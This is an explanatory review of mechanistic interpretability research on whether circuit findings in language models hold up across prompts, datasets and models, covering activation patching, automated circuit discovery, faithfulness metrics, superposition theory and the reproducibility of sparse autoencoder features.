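# Superposition and the reliability of circuit findings: do they survive changes of prompt, dataset and model?

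## What a circuit claim says and how it is tested

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network's behaviour by reverse-engineering its internal computations. Much of their work concerns circuits. A circuit is a small subset of a model's parts, together with the connections between them, that researchers claim produces one particular behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. They typically find it by studying one model on sentences built to a fixed pattern. Whether the finding still holds when the wording, the data, the method of measurement or the model changes depends a good deal on how much the researchers meant to claim.

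Superposition is one reason to expect problems with circuit claims. A network in superposition represents more features (properties of the input, such as "this word is a name") than it has dimensions. The features have to share neurons and directions, so activity in one looks like slight activity in others. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated superposition in small artificial networks.

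### The transformer as a graph

The language models in this research are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block contains several attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to the current one; a head's attention pattern, a set of weights over the tokens, fixes where it reads from. The MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron) then processes each token's vector separately. Neither block overwrites what it finds. As Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update, for each token and each layer:

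new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

This running sum is the residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself but carries information between layers. They also showed that the heads in a layer work independently and add their outputs to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

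Every attention head and MLP block reads a sum of earlier components' outputs, so researchers can replace one component's contribution and leave the rest unchanged. This lets them treat the model as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge wherever one component reads another's output. A circuit is a subgraph of this graph. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 such edges in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads. Researchers choose how finely to divide the model. Some circuits consist of whole heads and MLP blocks, while others include single neurons or treat the same head at two token positions as separate nodes.

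### Patching and ablation

The basic experiment is activation patching. Take the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a competent model completes with "Mary". Change the second "John" to "Mary" and the right answer becomes "John". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs:

1. Run the model on the first (clean) prompt and store the output of every component.
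2. Run it on the second (corrupted) prompt and record its answer.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's output with the stored clean one.

If the third run moves the answer back towards "Mary", that component carries information that affects the choice. The usual measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, scaled so that the corrupted run scores 0 and the clean run scores 1.

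A patching experiment can only detect components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these will find parts that distinguish the two people, but it will miss any part that registers "the answer is a country", since that part does the same thing in both runs. The results also depend on the direction of copying. Copying clean signals into a corrupted run shows which components are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted signals into a clean run shows which ones are necessary for it. The two tests can give different results, because corrupting one head changes nothing if another can supply the answer alone, and restoring one head changes nothing if the answer needs both.

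Ablation uses the same operation to remove a component's contribution. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average output as a constant. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a set of reference prompts, which removes whatever varies across those prompts and keeps whatever is constant. In sentences like the one about John and Mary, a name always repeats, so an average over them would preserve the fact of repetition. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three different names. Resampling ablation, also called interchange intervention or counterfactual ablation, inserts the value the component took on another actual prompt, so it is a value the component really can produce. Results can depend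 on which ablation is used. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) recovered the known circuits of two tiny transformers perfectly with zeros and poorly with corrupted values.

### The indirect object circuit of 2022

The John-and-Mary prompt comes from Wang and colleagues at Redwood Research, and the circuit they published in 2022 has been the field's standard test case since. They called the task indirect object identification (IOI) and generated sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small preferred the indirect object to the repeated subject in 99.3% of 100,000 examples, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

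The proposed explanation is a three-step algorithm that finds all the names so far (Mary, John, John), removes the name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains.

Wang and colleagues found the heads behind these steps by working backwards from the output, using a variant of patching that changes a head's effect on one chosen target and holds its other effects fixed. They found three Name Mover heads nearest the output. These heads attend from the last position in the sentence, mostly to the indirect object, which they copy to the output. When given a name to read, they put it among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. Four S-Inhibition heads (S for subject) steer the Name Movers away from "John" by lowering their attention to the repeated name. The S-Inhibition heads in turn depend on Duplicate Token heads, which are active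 at the second "John" and attend to the first. Previous Token heads and Induction heads, working in series, provide much the same signal by another route.

Two further groups of heads fit the three-step account less well. Negative Name Movers push the output away from the correct name; Wang and colleagues guessed that this hedges against confident mistakes. They found the second group, Backup Name Movers, only because they knocked out all three Name Movers at once. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by just 5%, because other heads had taken over the copying. Wang and colleagues added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, which brought it to 26 heads in seven classes, or 1.1% of all pairs of head and token position. They left the MLP blocks in place throughout and did not explain them, although the model cannot do the task with every MLP block after the first layer removed.

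### Automatic circuit discovery

All of this took a great deal of manual work, so Conmy and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It starts with the complete graph and works from the output back to the input. At each component, it tries removing each incoming edge by giving that edge its value from the corrupted prompt. It then measures how far the output distribution has moved from the full model's, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. If removing the edge raises the divergence by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC removes it permanently. On prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where the model should pick a later year, ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. The algorithm needs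 a separate run of the model for each edge it tries.

Edge attribution patching (EAP), from Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaces those runs with an estimate. For an edge whose signal is z on the clean prompt and z′ on the corrupted one, the score is

(z′ − z) · (gradient of the loss at the receiving component's input)

An edge's score is the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change if the signal moved slightly, multiplied by how far patching would move the signal. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every edge, and the researcher keeps the k edges with the largest absolute scores. The approximation is crude. On a task about completing Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found only a weak correlation between these scores and the true effects of patching (R² = 0.27), even though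 the resulting circuits matched the hand-made ones about as well as ACDC's did, or better.

A straight-line estimate is least accurate where the loss is locally flat, because the gradient there is near zero even if a full replacement would change the loss substantially. Hanna and colleagues therefore averaged the gradient over several points (five in practice) between the corrupted and clean inputs, a method called EAP with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG. Its results can differ greatly from those of plain EAP. For subject-verb agreement, circuits found by plain EAP did not reproduce the model's behaviour at all until they contained 1,000 edges, partly because plain EAP undervalued the edge from the input to the first MLP block. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replaces integrated gradients with another scoring rule, RelP, and keeps the surrounding procedure.

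### Scoring a circuit and comparing two

To test a finished circuit C, researchers run the model on clean prompts while ablating everything outside C. If the behaviour survives, the circuit is faithful. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, observe that the metrics remain largely unstandardised, but their own definition is now common:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty))

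Here m is a measure of task performance, usually the average logit difference, "full" is the intact model and "empty" is the model with every component ablated. Suppose the full model scores 3.5, the empty one −0.5 and the circuit 2.7. Faithfulness is then (2.7 + 0.5) / (3.5 + 0.5) = 3.2 / 4.0 = 0.80. A value of 1 means that the circuit performs as well as the full model, and 0 means that it performs no better than the empty one. A circuit that leaves out heads that lower m can score above 1, and one that favours the wrong answer more strongly than the empty model does scores below 0.

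Other formulas can give different values for the same circuit. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide the circuit's logit difference by the model's, which in the invented example gives 2.7 / 3.5 = 0.77. This ratio equals the normalised faithfulness only if the empty model scores exactly zero. The empty model scores close to zero when the corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with a third name, because both candidates are then about equally likely. When the corrupted prompt swaps the names instead, the empty model prefers the wrong one. If it scores −3.5, a circuit that still scores 2.7 has a normalised faithfulness of 0.89. Wang and colleagues reported the gap between circuit and model, 0.46 out of 3.56, which means that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance. ACDC uses KL divergence,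 which compares whole output distributions rather than the scores of two names. A reported faithfulness of 0.85 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the formula and the ablation used.

Faithfulness also depends on the size of the circuit, because adding edges generally helps. Mueller and colleagues therefore measure it at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. The area under the curve shows how well a method finds parts that help the behaviour. The area between the curve and 1 shows how closely the circuits match the full model, including parts that hinder the behaviour, and a perfect score is 0. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) used the same two measures for an open competition. EAP-IG did best on average by both measures among the methods that Mueller and colleagues compared. Surprisingly, exact patching of every edge, which EAP-IG approximates,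 sometimes did far worse. On IOI in a small Qwen model, it scored 0.49 on the second measure, against 0.02 for EAP-IG. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for exact patching, which may account for some of the gap. But both methods score edges one at a time, whereas a circuit test ablates thousands together, and the individual effects may not sum to the combined effect.

The common measure for comparing two circuits is Jaccard overlap, the number of shared parts divided by the number of distinct parts across both circuits. If one search returns 10 edges, another returns 8, and 6 edges appear in both, the two circuits contain 10 + 8 − 6 = 12 distinct edges and their overlap is 6 / 12 = 0.5. Whether an overlap is high depends on which parts are counted. Two random sets of 1,000 edges from GPT-2 small would have an overlap of less than 0.02, while two random halves of its heads and MLP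 blocks would have an overlap of about a third.

Measuring the overlap between circuits cannot replace testing their faithfulness. Hanna and colleagues showed this with two tasks in GPT-2 small, naming the country a capital belongs to and naming the category a thing belongs to. The two circuits had a component overlap of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task. Overlap is symmetrical, so it cannot reflect this difference. It also treats all parts as equal, so a circuit can lose an indispensable edge with almost no change in its overlap score.

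### Four claims of rising strength

The weakest claim a circuit paper can make is that the parts it identifies are enough to produce the model's behaviour on the prompts tested, which is what faithfulness measures. This claim needs only a mild test. Researchers can draw fresh prompts from the same templates, or repeat the search with another sample or scoring method, and check whether the score and the parts change. Heimersheim and Nanda say explicitly that patching results don't support conclusions about behaviour outside the prompt distribution that produced them.

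Few papers limit their claims to the prompts they tested. They describe, for example, "the circuit for indirect object identification" (IOI), a task that also includes passive sentences, sentences about three people and names that never occurred in the sample. If a circuit suffices for the task, it should stay faithful when the wording or content changes but the task stays the same. Mueller and colleagues include a small version of this test in their benchmark, whose private IOI test set contains only new names and objects. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, went further by finding a circuit on one variant of a task, measuring it on a second variant, and comparing it with the circuit found directly on the second. Only 43 of 136 pairs of variants, across four tasks and three models, transferred in both directions, so sufficiency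 on the sampled prompts evidently does not guarantee sufficiency for the task.

A third claim, about mechanism, is that these parts are how the model does the task. Even a perfect faithfulness score cannot establish this. Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary model that contains two identical circuits, either of which can produce the answer. Each circuit is perfectly faithful but is only half of the mechanism. They therefore also required completeness, meaning that the circuit and the model should still perform alike after any set of heads is removed from both. Their own circuit passed when they removed heads at random or a class at a time. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found some whose removal made the circuit and model differ by 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. They also required minimality, meaning that every head in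 the circuit must make a difference in some setting. Every head passed, though some contributed only about 1%.

Another reason for caution is that a circuit can combine two mechanisms without its scores showing it. Rai and colleagues found circuits for addition and for tracking which object is in which box, and each failed on the other's task. In Llama-3.1 8B, the addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. But a single circuit found on an even mixture of the two sets of prompts scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The standard methods average edge scores over all prompts, so they return one circuit even if the model processes some prompts differently from others.

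Changing the data can test a claimed mechanism if the proposed algorithm makes a distinctive prediction about the new data. If both names are repeated, for instance by adding a sentence about Mary's day between the trip to the store and John's gift, the three-step algorithm has no name left to output. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time on these prompts, up from under 1%. This is some support for the idea that the model relies on detecting repetition, but a model that relied on nothing else should have done much worse. Changing the model can also test the claim, if researchers build the new model around a known mechanism and check whether the search recovers it.

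The strongest claim is universality, the idea that other models do the task the same way. Testing it means repeating the analysis in a model with another training seed, size or family. Heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so researchers can't match them across models by number. They have to decide what counts as "the same" and compare the roles of heads, or the algorithm as a whole, which takes more judgement than calculating a Jaccard score. Wang and colleagues took a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up from GPT-2 small. They again found a sparse set of heads that wrote directly to the output, but not all of these heads attended to the two names.

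## Theory: how superposition blurs the boundaries of a circuit

A circuit claim separates the parts of a model that do a task from the parts the task doesn't need. Superposition makes them hard to separate, because features that share neurons and directions also share the weights that read and write them. Theorists have worked out when sharing helps a model, which inputs it causes errors on, and how much computation the same few neurons could support. It is much less clear whether trained language models compute this way.

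### Storing more features than dimensions

The toy network of Elhage and colleagues squeezes n feature values through a layer of only m dimensions, fewer than n, and then has to recover them. Each value in the list x is zero with probability S (the sparsity) and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network computes

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is one feature's direction in the narrow layer h. The ReLU function turns negative numbers into zero, and b contains a learned constant, or bias, for each feature. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on features marked as important. Each diagonal entry of the matrix WᵀW is the squared length of one feature's direction. Every other entry is the interference between two features, which is the amount by which activity in one leaks into the reading of the other.

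With five features and two dimensions, the arrangement the network learns depends on how sparse the features are. If the features are always active, the network gives the two most important ones a dimension each and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity it stores four features in two pairs, and the features in each pair point in opposite directions. At 90% it stores all five, spaced evenly like the corners of a pentagon. The same network without the ReLU never shares dimensions, however sparse the data.

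The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the reason with a smaller example. A network stores two yes-or-no features, each present with probability p, in one dimension as +1 and −1. A positive value means the first feature is present, and a negative value means the second is. The network fails only when both are present, because they cancel and it detects neither. Its expected squared error is 2p², against p for a network that stores one feature perfectly and always treats the other as absent. At p = 0.05, these errors are 0.005 and 0.05. The ReLU is essential because no linear readout of the shared dimension can recover more than half of either feature's variance.

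### Five features in a pentagon

The pentagon shows how features can interfere with each other. Its features, labelled A to E in order around the circle, have directions of length 1. Adjacent features are 72° apart and overlap by cos 72° = 0.31, while non-adjacent features are 144° apart and overlap by −0.81. If only C is active, at 1, the network's raw reading is 1 for C, 0.31 for B and D, and −0.81 for A and E. The ReLU removes the negative readings. A bias of −0.31 removes the two small positive ones but also reduces C's reading to 0.69.

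| Active features (each at 1) | Raw readings A, B, C, D, E | After bias and ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| C | −0.81, 0.31, 1, 0.31, −0.81 | only C, at 0.69 |
| B and D | −0.5, 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5 | only C, at 0.31 |
| B and C | −0.5, 1.31, 1.31, −0.5, −1.62 | B and C, at 1 each |

When B and D are active together, each adds 0.31 to the reading of C, which lies between them. The total of 0.62 is more than the bias can remove, so C appears to be active when it isn't. B and D also suppress each other, and both disappear from the output. A better bias would not fix this, because the vector in the narrow layer is identical to the one that C alone would produce at a strength of 0.62, so no later part of the network can distinguish the two inputs.

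Suppose a researcher tests the C reading by presenting features one at a time. It passes every test, and it also does well on the training data, where at 90% sparsity B and D occur together on only 1% of inputs. On data where B and D usually occur together, the same reading is wrong most of the time, even though the network and the meaning of each feature are unchanged. A circuit that relies on the C reading would fail in the same way, and tests on prompts that keep B and D apart would not reveal the failure.

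A real model has far more room than a pentagon. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, give the minimum average squared overlap for F features in d dimensions as

(F − d) / (d(F − 1))

The minimum average squared overlap between features is 0.375 for the pentagon and about 0.001 for a vast number of features in 1,000 dimensions, where a typical overlap is therefore about 0.03. Borobia and colleagues found that random directions come within 0.05% of this minimum. One active feature would therefore hardly disturb another, but ten active features that each had an overlap of 0.03 with an eleventh would together add 0.3 to its reading, about as much as a neighbour in the pentagon. In a wide model, harmful interference therefore comes more from combinations of many features than from any single pair.

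A neuron can respond to several unrelated things without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that rotating two perpendicular feature directions by 45° makes each of two neurons respond to both features, yet the features still don't interfere with each other. Superposition requires that the feature directions overlap and that the features remain recoverable. Finding the same neuron in two circuits doesn't establish either condition.

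### Computing with shared neurons

So far the network has only stored features and read them back. A circuit also has to compute new features from old ones, such as "this name has occurred before and it is the subject". Elhage and colleagues trained a small network on a similar task, outputting the absolute value of each of many sparse inputs. Computing each value separately takes two neurons, one for positive inputs and one for negative. The trained network instead shared neurons between inputs. Some neurons excited the wrong outputs, others inhibited those outputs, and the final ReLU set any negative results to zero.

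Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, asked how far such sharing can go. Their test case is to compute the AND of every pair among m yes-or-no features. One neuron per pair is enough, since ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) equals 1 only if both features are present, but 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs. Their construction needs far fewer neurons in the long run:

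1. Connect each neuron to a random subset of the features with weight 1, and set its bias to −1. The neuron is then active only if at least two features in its subset are present.
2. To read the AND of features k and l, average the outputs of all neurons that are connected to both.

If k and l are both present, every neuron in this group is active. If k is present without l, a neuron in the group is active only when another feature from its subset is also present. This is rare as long as few features are active at once, and the averaging reduces its effect.

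Hänni and colleagues show that a deep network can imitate a whole circuit of logic gates, m gates wide, with about m^(2/3) neurons, up to logarithmic factors, even when the inputs are themselves in superposition. A single layer needs only about √m. In the deep network, the small errors of one layer would grow in the next, so Hänni and colleagues add an error-correction layer after each layer that computes. For 1,000 features, √m is about 32 and m^(2/3) is 100, but these figures leave out the logarithmic factors, which are very large. In the simplest version, where the inputs are not in superposition, the required width includes a factor of the eighth power of log m, which Shi and colleagues put at 25 billion for a million features. The result shows that such sharing is possible, but it does not give a realistic width for any actual model.

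In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) proved an upper limit on how many features a layer can compute. The limit applies to networks whose weights determine which list of m′ ANDs they compute. There are so many possible lists that specifying one takes about m′ log m′ bits, and the weights have to hold that information. A layer of n neurons has about n² weights, so with a fixed number of bits per weight it can compute at most about n²/log n features, whereas it can store a number that grows exponentially with n. Adler and Shavit also constructed a network that comes close to the limit, using about √m′ · log m′ neurons and making no errors, provided that few inputs are active at once. The single-layer network of Hänni and colleagues exceeds this number of features, but the limit doesn't apply to it because it always computes the same complete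 set of pairs, so its weights don't have to encode a choice.

These bounds allow many features to share the same neurons. In a layer near the limit, the number of computed features grows almost as the square of the number of neurons, and in the random-subset construction every AND is spread over many neurons. A researcher looking for the neurons that compute one particular AND would find many, each of which also helps compute many other ANDs.

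A layer can have a very low average error and still fail on most inputs. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) describes a layer whose expected fraction of wrong outputs is below 10⁻²¹, but which has so many outputs that at least one is wrong on most inputs. An average score, including a circuit's faithfulness score, can hide the same kind of failure.

### Interference weights

When two layers both hold features in superposition, the connections between those features also overlap. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) shows this by treating the network of Elhage and colleagues as a very simple circuit, in which each feature should pass its value to itself and to nothing else. The ideal weights are 1 from each feature to itself and 0 everywhere else. In the pentagon, however, the effective weights also include 0.31 between neighbours and −0.81 between the rest. These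 20 extra connections are interference weights. Signals flow through them, but they contribute nothing useful and exist only because the layer is too narrow.

Training the same network twice can show which weights are useful and which are interference. Olah and colleagues put 100 features into 20 dimensions and trained the network from two different random seeds. The useful weights were clearly positive in both runs, but the interference weights of one run were unrelated to those of the other. With longer training, the useful weights agreed perfectly between runs, but the interference weights still did not.

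A threshold can separate interference weights from useful ones only if the interference is smaller. Olah and colleagues built a harder case, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a more complicated pattern of intended connections, in which many useful weights were no larger than the interference. One alternative to a threshold is to ablate each connection and keep it if the network's loss gets worse. Another is to compare the weights with those of an ideal network that has enough dimensions for every feature. Both require a lot of computation, because the number of possible connections is the square of the number of features. Ten million features, a realistic number for the dictionaries that researchers now extract from large models, would give 100 trillion connections. Olah and colleagues also tried proxies that require less computation, such as a connection's average effect. The results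 were more promising when they measured how much of the total benefit to the loss a proxy retained.

Interference weights are a much smaller problem when a researcher explains the model's behaviour on a single prompt, because only a few features are active and most connections carry no signal. A description that is valid for all inputs can't ignore connections on that basis. Including the interference weights makes it consist largely of connections that serve no purpose, but omitting them makes it wrong on inputs where several of them act together, as B and D do in the pentagon. Olah and colleagues think this may be the main obstacle to explaining a model as a whole, though they describe their note as preliminary and ask readers to hold its claims with low confidence. They also aren't sure that ignoring interference weights is acceptable in safety research.

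### Do trained networks compute in superposition?

A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training finds them. A network that Dan Braun and colleagues trained in 2025 seemed for a while to be a clear example of training finding such weights. It had 50 hidden neurons and was trained to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. A network that computed the ReLU of 50 inputs perfectly and ignored the rest would have an average error of 0.083 per feature. The trained network had a lower error, apparently because each of its neurons processed several inputs.

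Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a flaw in the task. The network embedded its inputs along random directions that were not quite perpendicular, and a connection around the neurons carried this embedded input straight to the output. In effect, the neurons had to produce

y = ReLU(x) + Mx

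where the matrix M mixes a little of every other input into each target. When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the advantage vanished. A network that had already learned with the mixing in place also fell back to the error of the 50-input solution as soon as they trained it further on clean targets. For small amounts of mixing, more mixing gave a larger advantage. The neurons seem to have learned to exploit M, although Bhagat and colleagues could not fully reconstruct how.

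Stefan Heimersheim, a co-author of that paper, soon helped find a version of the task that does appear to produce computation in superposition. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the mixing and changed the loss. With the usual squared error, the network again handled half the inputs and ignored the others. With the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors much more heavily, it handled all 100 about equally well. The solution that handled only 50 inputs had about 28 times the loss of this one. Every other exponent above 2 that they tried had a similar effect.

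They also worked out the mechanism. Each feature activates its own set of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 features. To check this, they placed the activity produced by one feature on another feature's neurons, and the network's strongest output moved to the second feature in every case. The arrangement resembles the random subsets of Hänni and colleagues, but the outputs are systematically too small, which limits the leakage into inactive features. Borobia and colleagues found that the choice of loss had a similarly sharp effect across 400 small networks. With a fourth-power loss, the unavoidable leakage between features was within 0.02% of the theoretical minimum, but with squared error it was 18 to 32 times the minimum.

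So some trained networks compute in superposition, but changing the exponent in the loss is enough to prevent it. Developers train language models with other losses, so this result doesn't show whether language models compute in superposition. Learned solutions can also differ from the constructions. *Compressed Computation* (2025), a separate study of the all-pairs AND task, found a dense circuit that reads each AND from a weighted sum over many neurons. Freezing the first layer at random values led to a similar pattern of readings, so it is unclear how much the first layer had learned.

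Hänni and colleagues proved that in a wide enough layer with random weights, a suitable linear readout can recover the AND of any two features, although nothing has trained the layer to compute it. Shi and colleagues describe the resulting problem as a gap between existence and use. A researcher may be able to read a feature very accurately from a model's activations even though no later part of the model uses it. To show that the model relies on the feature, the researcher has to intervene on it and observe a change in behaviour. Circuit researchers do intervene, which protects them from the simplest form of mistaking existence for use. But the theory of computation in superposition still consists mostly of possible mechanisms, and Shi and colleagues found no general account of when training selects one.

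Evidence from language models is indirect. If a model computes in superposition, it must remove interference while keeping real signals, so a change along one feature's direction should affect it more than an equally large change spread over two. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this in six models from different families. They pushed activations in an early layer along directions for concepts such as gender or wealth and measured the change in a late layer. They summarised the results with an exponent p, which is 2 if single directions have no special status and higher if they do. The value of p was typically about 2.3 for concept directions, compared with about 2.0 for random directions.

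The difference is consistent but modest. At an exponent of 2.3, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs to be only about 5% larger than a push along one of them to have the same effect. Imperfect estimates of the directions may hide a stronger effect. In a toy network with known features, the exponent was 3 to 3.4 for the true directions and fell as the researchers turned away from them. However, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that models might pull unusual activations back towards familiar ones for reasons unrelated to superposition.

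### When interference helps

All the constructions above treat interference as noise. This fits features that occur independently, but the features of real text are strongly correlated. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained Elhage and colleagues' network on Wikipedia text, with 10,000 common words as the features. Each input recorded which words appeared in a passage. When the narrow layer was very small, or when training penalised large weights, the network placed words that often occur together in similar directions. Activity for "December" then adds to the reading of "Christmas". Since the two words often appear in the same passages, this interference usually makes the reading more accurate.

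The pentagon shows a small version of this effect. When the adjacent features B and C are both active, each adds 0.31 to the other's output, which cancels the bias, so the network outputs the true value of 1 for both. When a feature is active alone, its output is only 0.69. Whether interference helps or harms therefore depends on which features are active together, and training can arrange the feature directions to suit the combinations in its data.

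Prieto and colleagues explained some patterns in language models that the older theory didn't predict, such as clusters of related words and months arranged in a circle. They also note that the arrangement suits the correlations in the training data, so on data with other correlations the interference no longer lines up with the signal. In a set of company accounts, for example, "December" may appear hundreds of times without "Christmas". The interference between them, which used to help, then produces false signals unless the bias removes it.

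### Predictions for circuits

This theory leads to three predictions about circuits. The predictions are based on proofs and toy networks, and apply to language models only to the extent that those models compute in superposition.

**Circuits should share parts, though any two may share few.** In the network that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained with the fourth-power loss, every neuron serves about 11 features, but two randomly chosen features share only about half a neuron on average. A comparison of two tasks could therefore find almost no overlap even if every neuron in the model has many roles. A large overlap would not prove superposition either, because a head that copies names could be useful in many tasks without any interference. The prediction that circuits share parts is clearest for single neurons. An MLP block contains thousands of them, so two tasks whose circuits both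 include the block may still use different neurons.

**A circuit should depend on the mix of inputs.** Rewording a prompt should do little harm if the same features still occur together. New prompts should cause more trouble if they combine features that the original template kept apart, or separate features that it always combined. The search for a circuit averages edge scores over the prompts, so an edge that mainly carries interference could be included on one dataset and left out on another. Superposition would be a poor explanation for failures that followed superficial changes of wording while the mix of features stayed the same.

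**Ablation should have side effects on other tasks.** If each feature has its own neuron, removing a neuron destroys one feature and leaves the rest intact. In the fourth-power network, removing a neuron should weaken 10 to 12 features by roughly a fifth to a seventh each. The usual faithfulness test cannot detect this damage because it scores only the task under study, so researchers would also have to measure unrelated tasks. Error correction might also hide the loss of a single neuron, so that the damage appears only after several are removed. Removing a component that tasks simply reuse should mostly harm tasks that need the same operation, whereas under superposition the removal should cause smaller losses in otherwise unrelated tasks.

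## Learned features: whether undoing superposition gives repeatable parts

If heads, MLP blocks and neurons each serve many features, one remedy is to build circuits from the features themselves. Researchers cannot read the features directly from the weights, so they train a second, much simpler network, usually a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to estimate them from the model's activations. Circuit research needs these features to be repeatable as well as readable. If a second run of the same procedure returned different features, a circuit built from them would depend on both the run and the model.

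### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes the activation vector h from one place in the model, such as the residual stream after a given layer, and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a long list, the dictionary. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write the two steps as

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder (first line) turns h into a code z, which has one number for every feature in the dictionary. None of these numbers is negative and nearly all are zero. The decoder (second line) multiplies each feature's number by that feature's direction, a column of W_dec, and adds up the results. Training minimises

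‖h − ĥ‖² + α · penalty(z)

The first term grows as the copy ĥ gets less accurate, and the second, weighted by α, grows as the code gets less sparse. In the original type of SAE, σ is the ReLU and the penalty is the sum of the numbers in z, known as the L1 penalty. A TopK SAE needs no penalty, because its σ keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Both types learn features without labels. Researchers name the features afterwards, usually by giving a language model the passages on which each one is active and asking what the passages have in common.

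Given enough sparse examples of the two-dimensional layer in the theory's pentagon network, an SAE with a dictionary of five could find the directions of A to E. It would still mistake B and D active together for a weak C, because its penalty is lower for C alone at 0.62 than for B and D at 1 each. An SAE relies on few features being active at once, and where this is false it makes the same mistakes as the network it is used to explain.

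Researchers still had good reasons to expect cleaner circuits from SAE features than from heads and neurons. Two tasks may use the same MLP block for unrelated purposes, and a circuit of features can separate those uses. Each node also comes with a description, so a reader can judge whether the proposed steps make sense. Some hoped for a complete list of a model's features, which might even let them verify that the model will never lie. Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that this hope assumes that a model has one objective decomposition into features and that SAEs can find it.

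### Two seeds, two dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose tested the presupposition by training SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed for the starting weights. An SAE's features have no fixed order, so to compare two SAEs they first had to match their features. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each feature in one SAE with exactly one in the other so that the average similarity is as high as possible. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two features' directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. They ran the matching once with the encoder's directions and once with the decoder's, and counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7. This threshold is generous because it allows an angle of about 45°, but two random directions in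 a space of hundreds of dimensions would almost never be that close.

Two SAEs with about 32,000 features each, trained on an MLP block of the small open model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. On Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, SAEs with 131,000 features shared only 30%. That is a Jaccard overlap of 0.18, because two dictionaries of 100 features that share 30 contain 170 distinct features between them, and 30 / 170 = 0.18.

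Training more SAEs slowly reduces the share of features found in only one of them. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. The curve that best fits this decline levels off above zero, so some features might never have a counterpart, even with more runs.

Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret, although shared features got better explanations on average. One unmatched feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87 out of 1 when a language model used it to predict where the feature would be active. Its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to small groups of characters inside longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two was 0.10. A researcher with only the second SAE might never have found the first feature.

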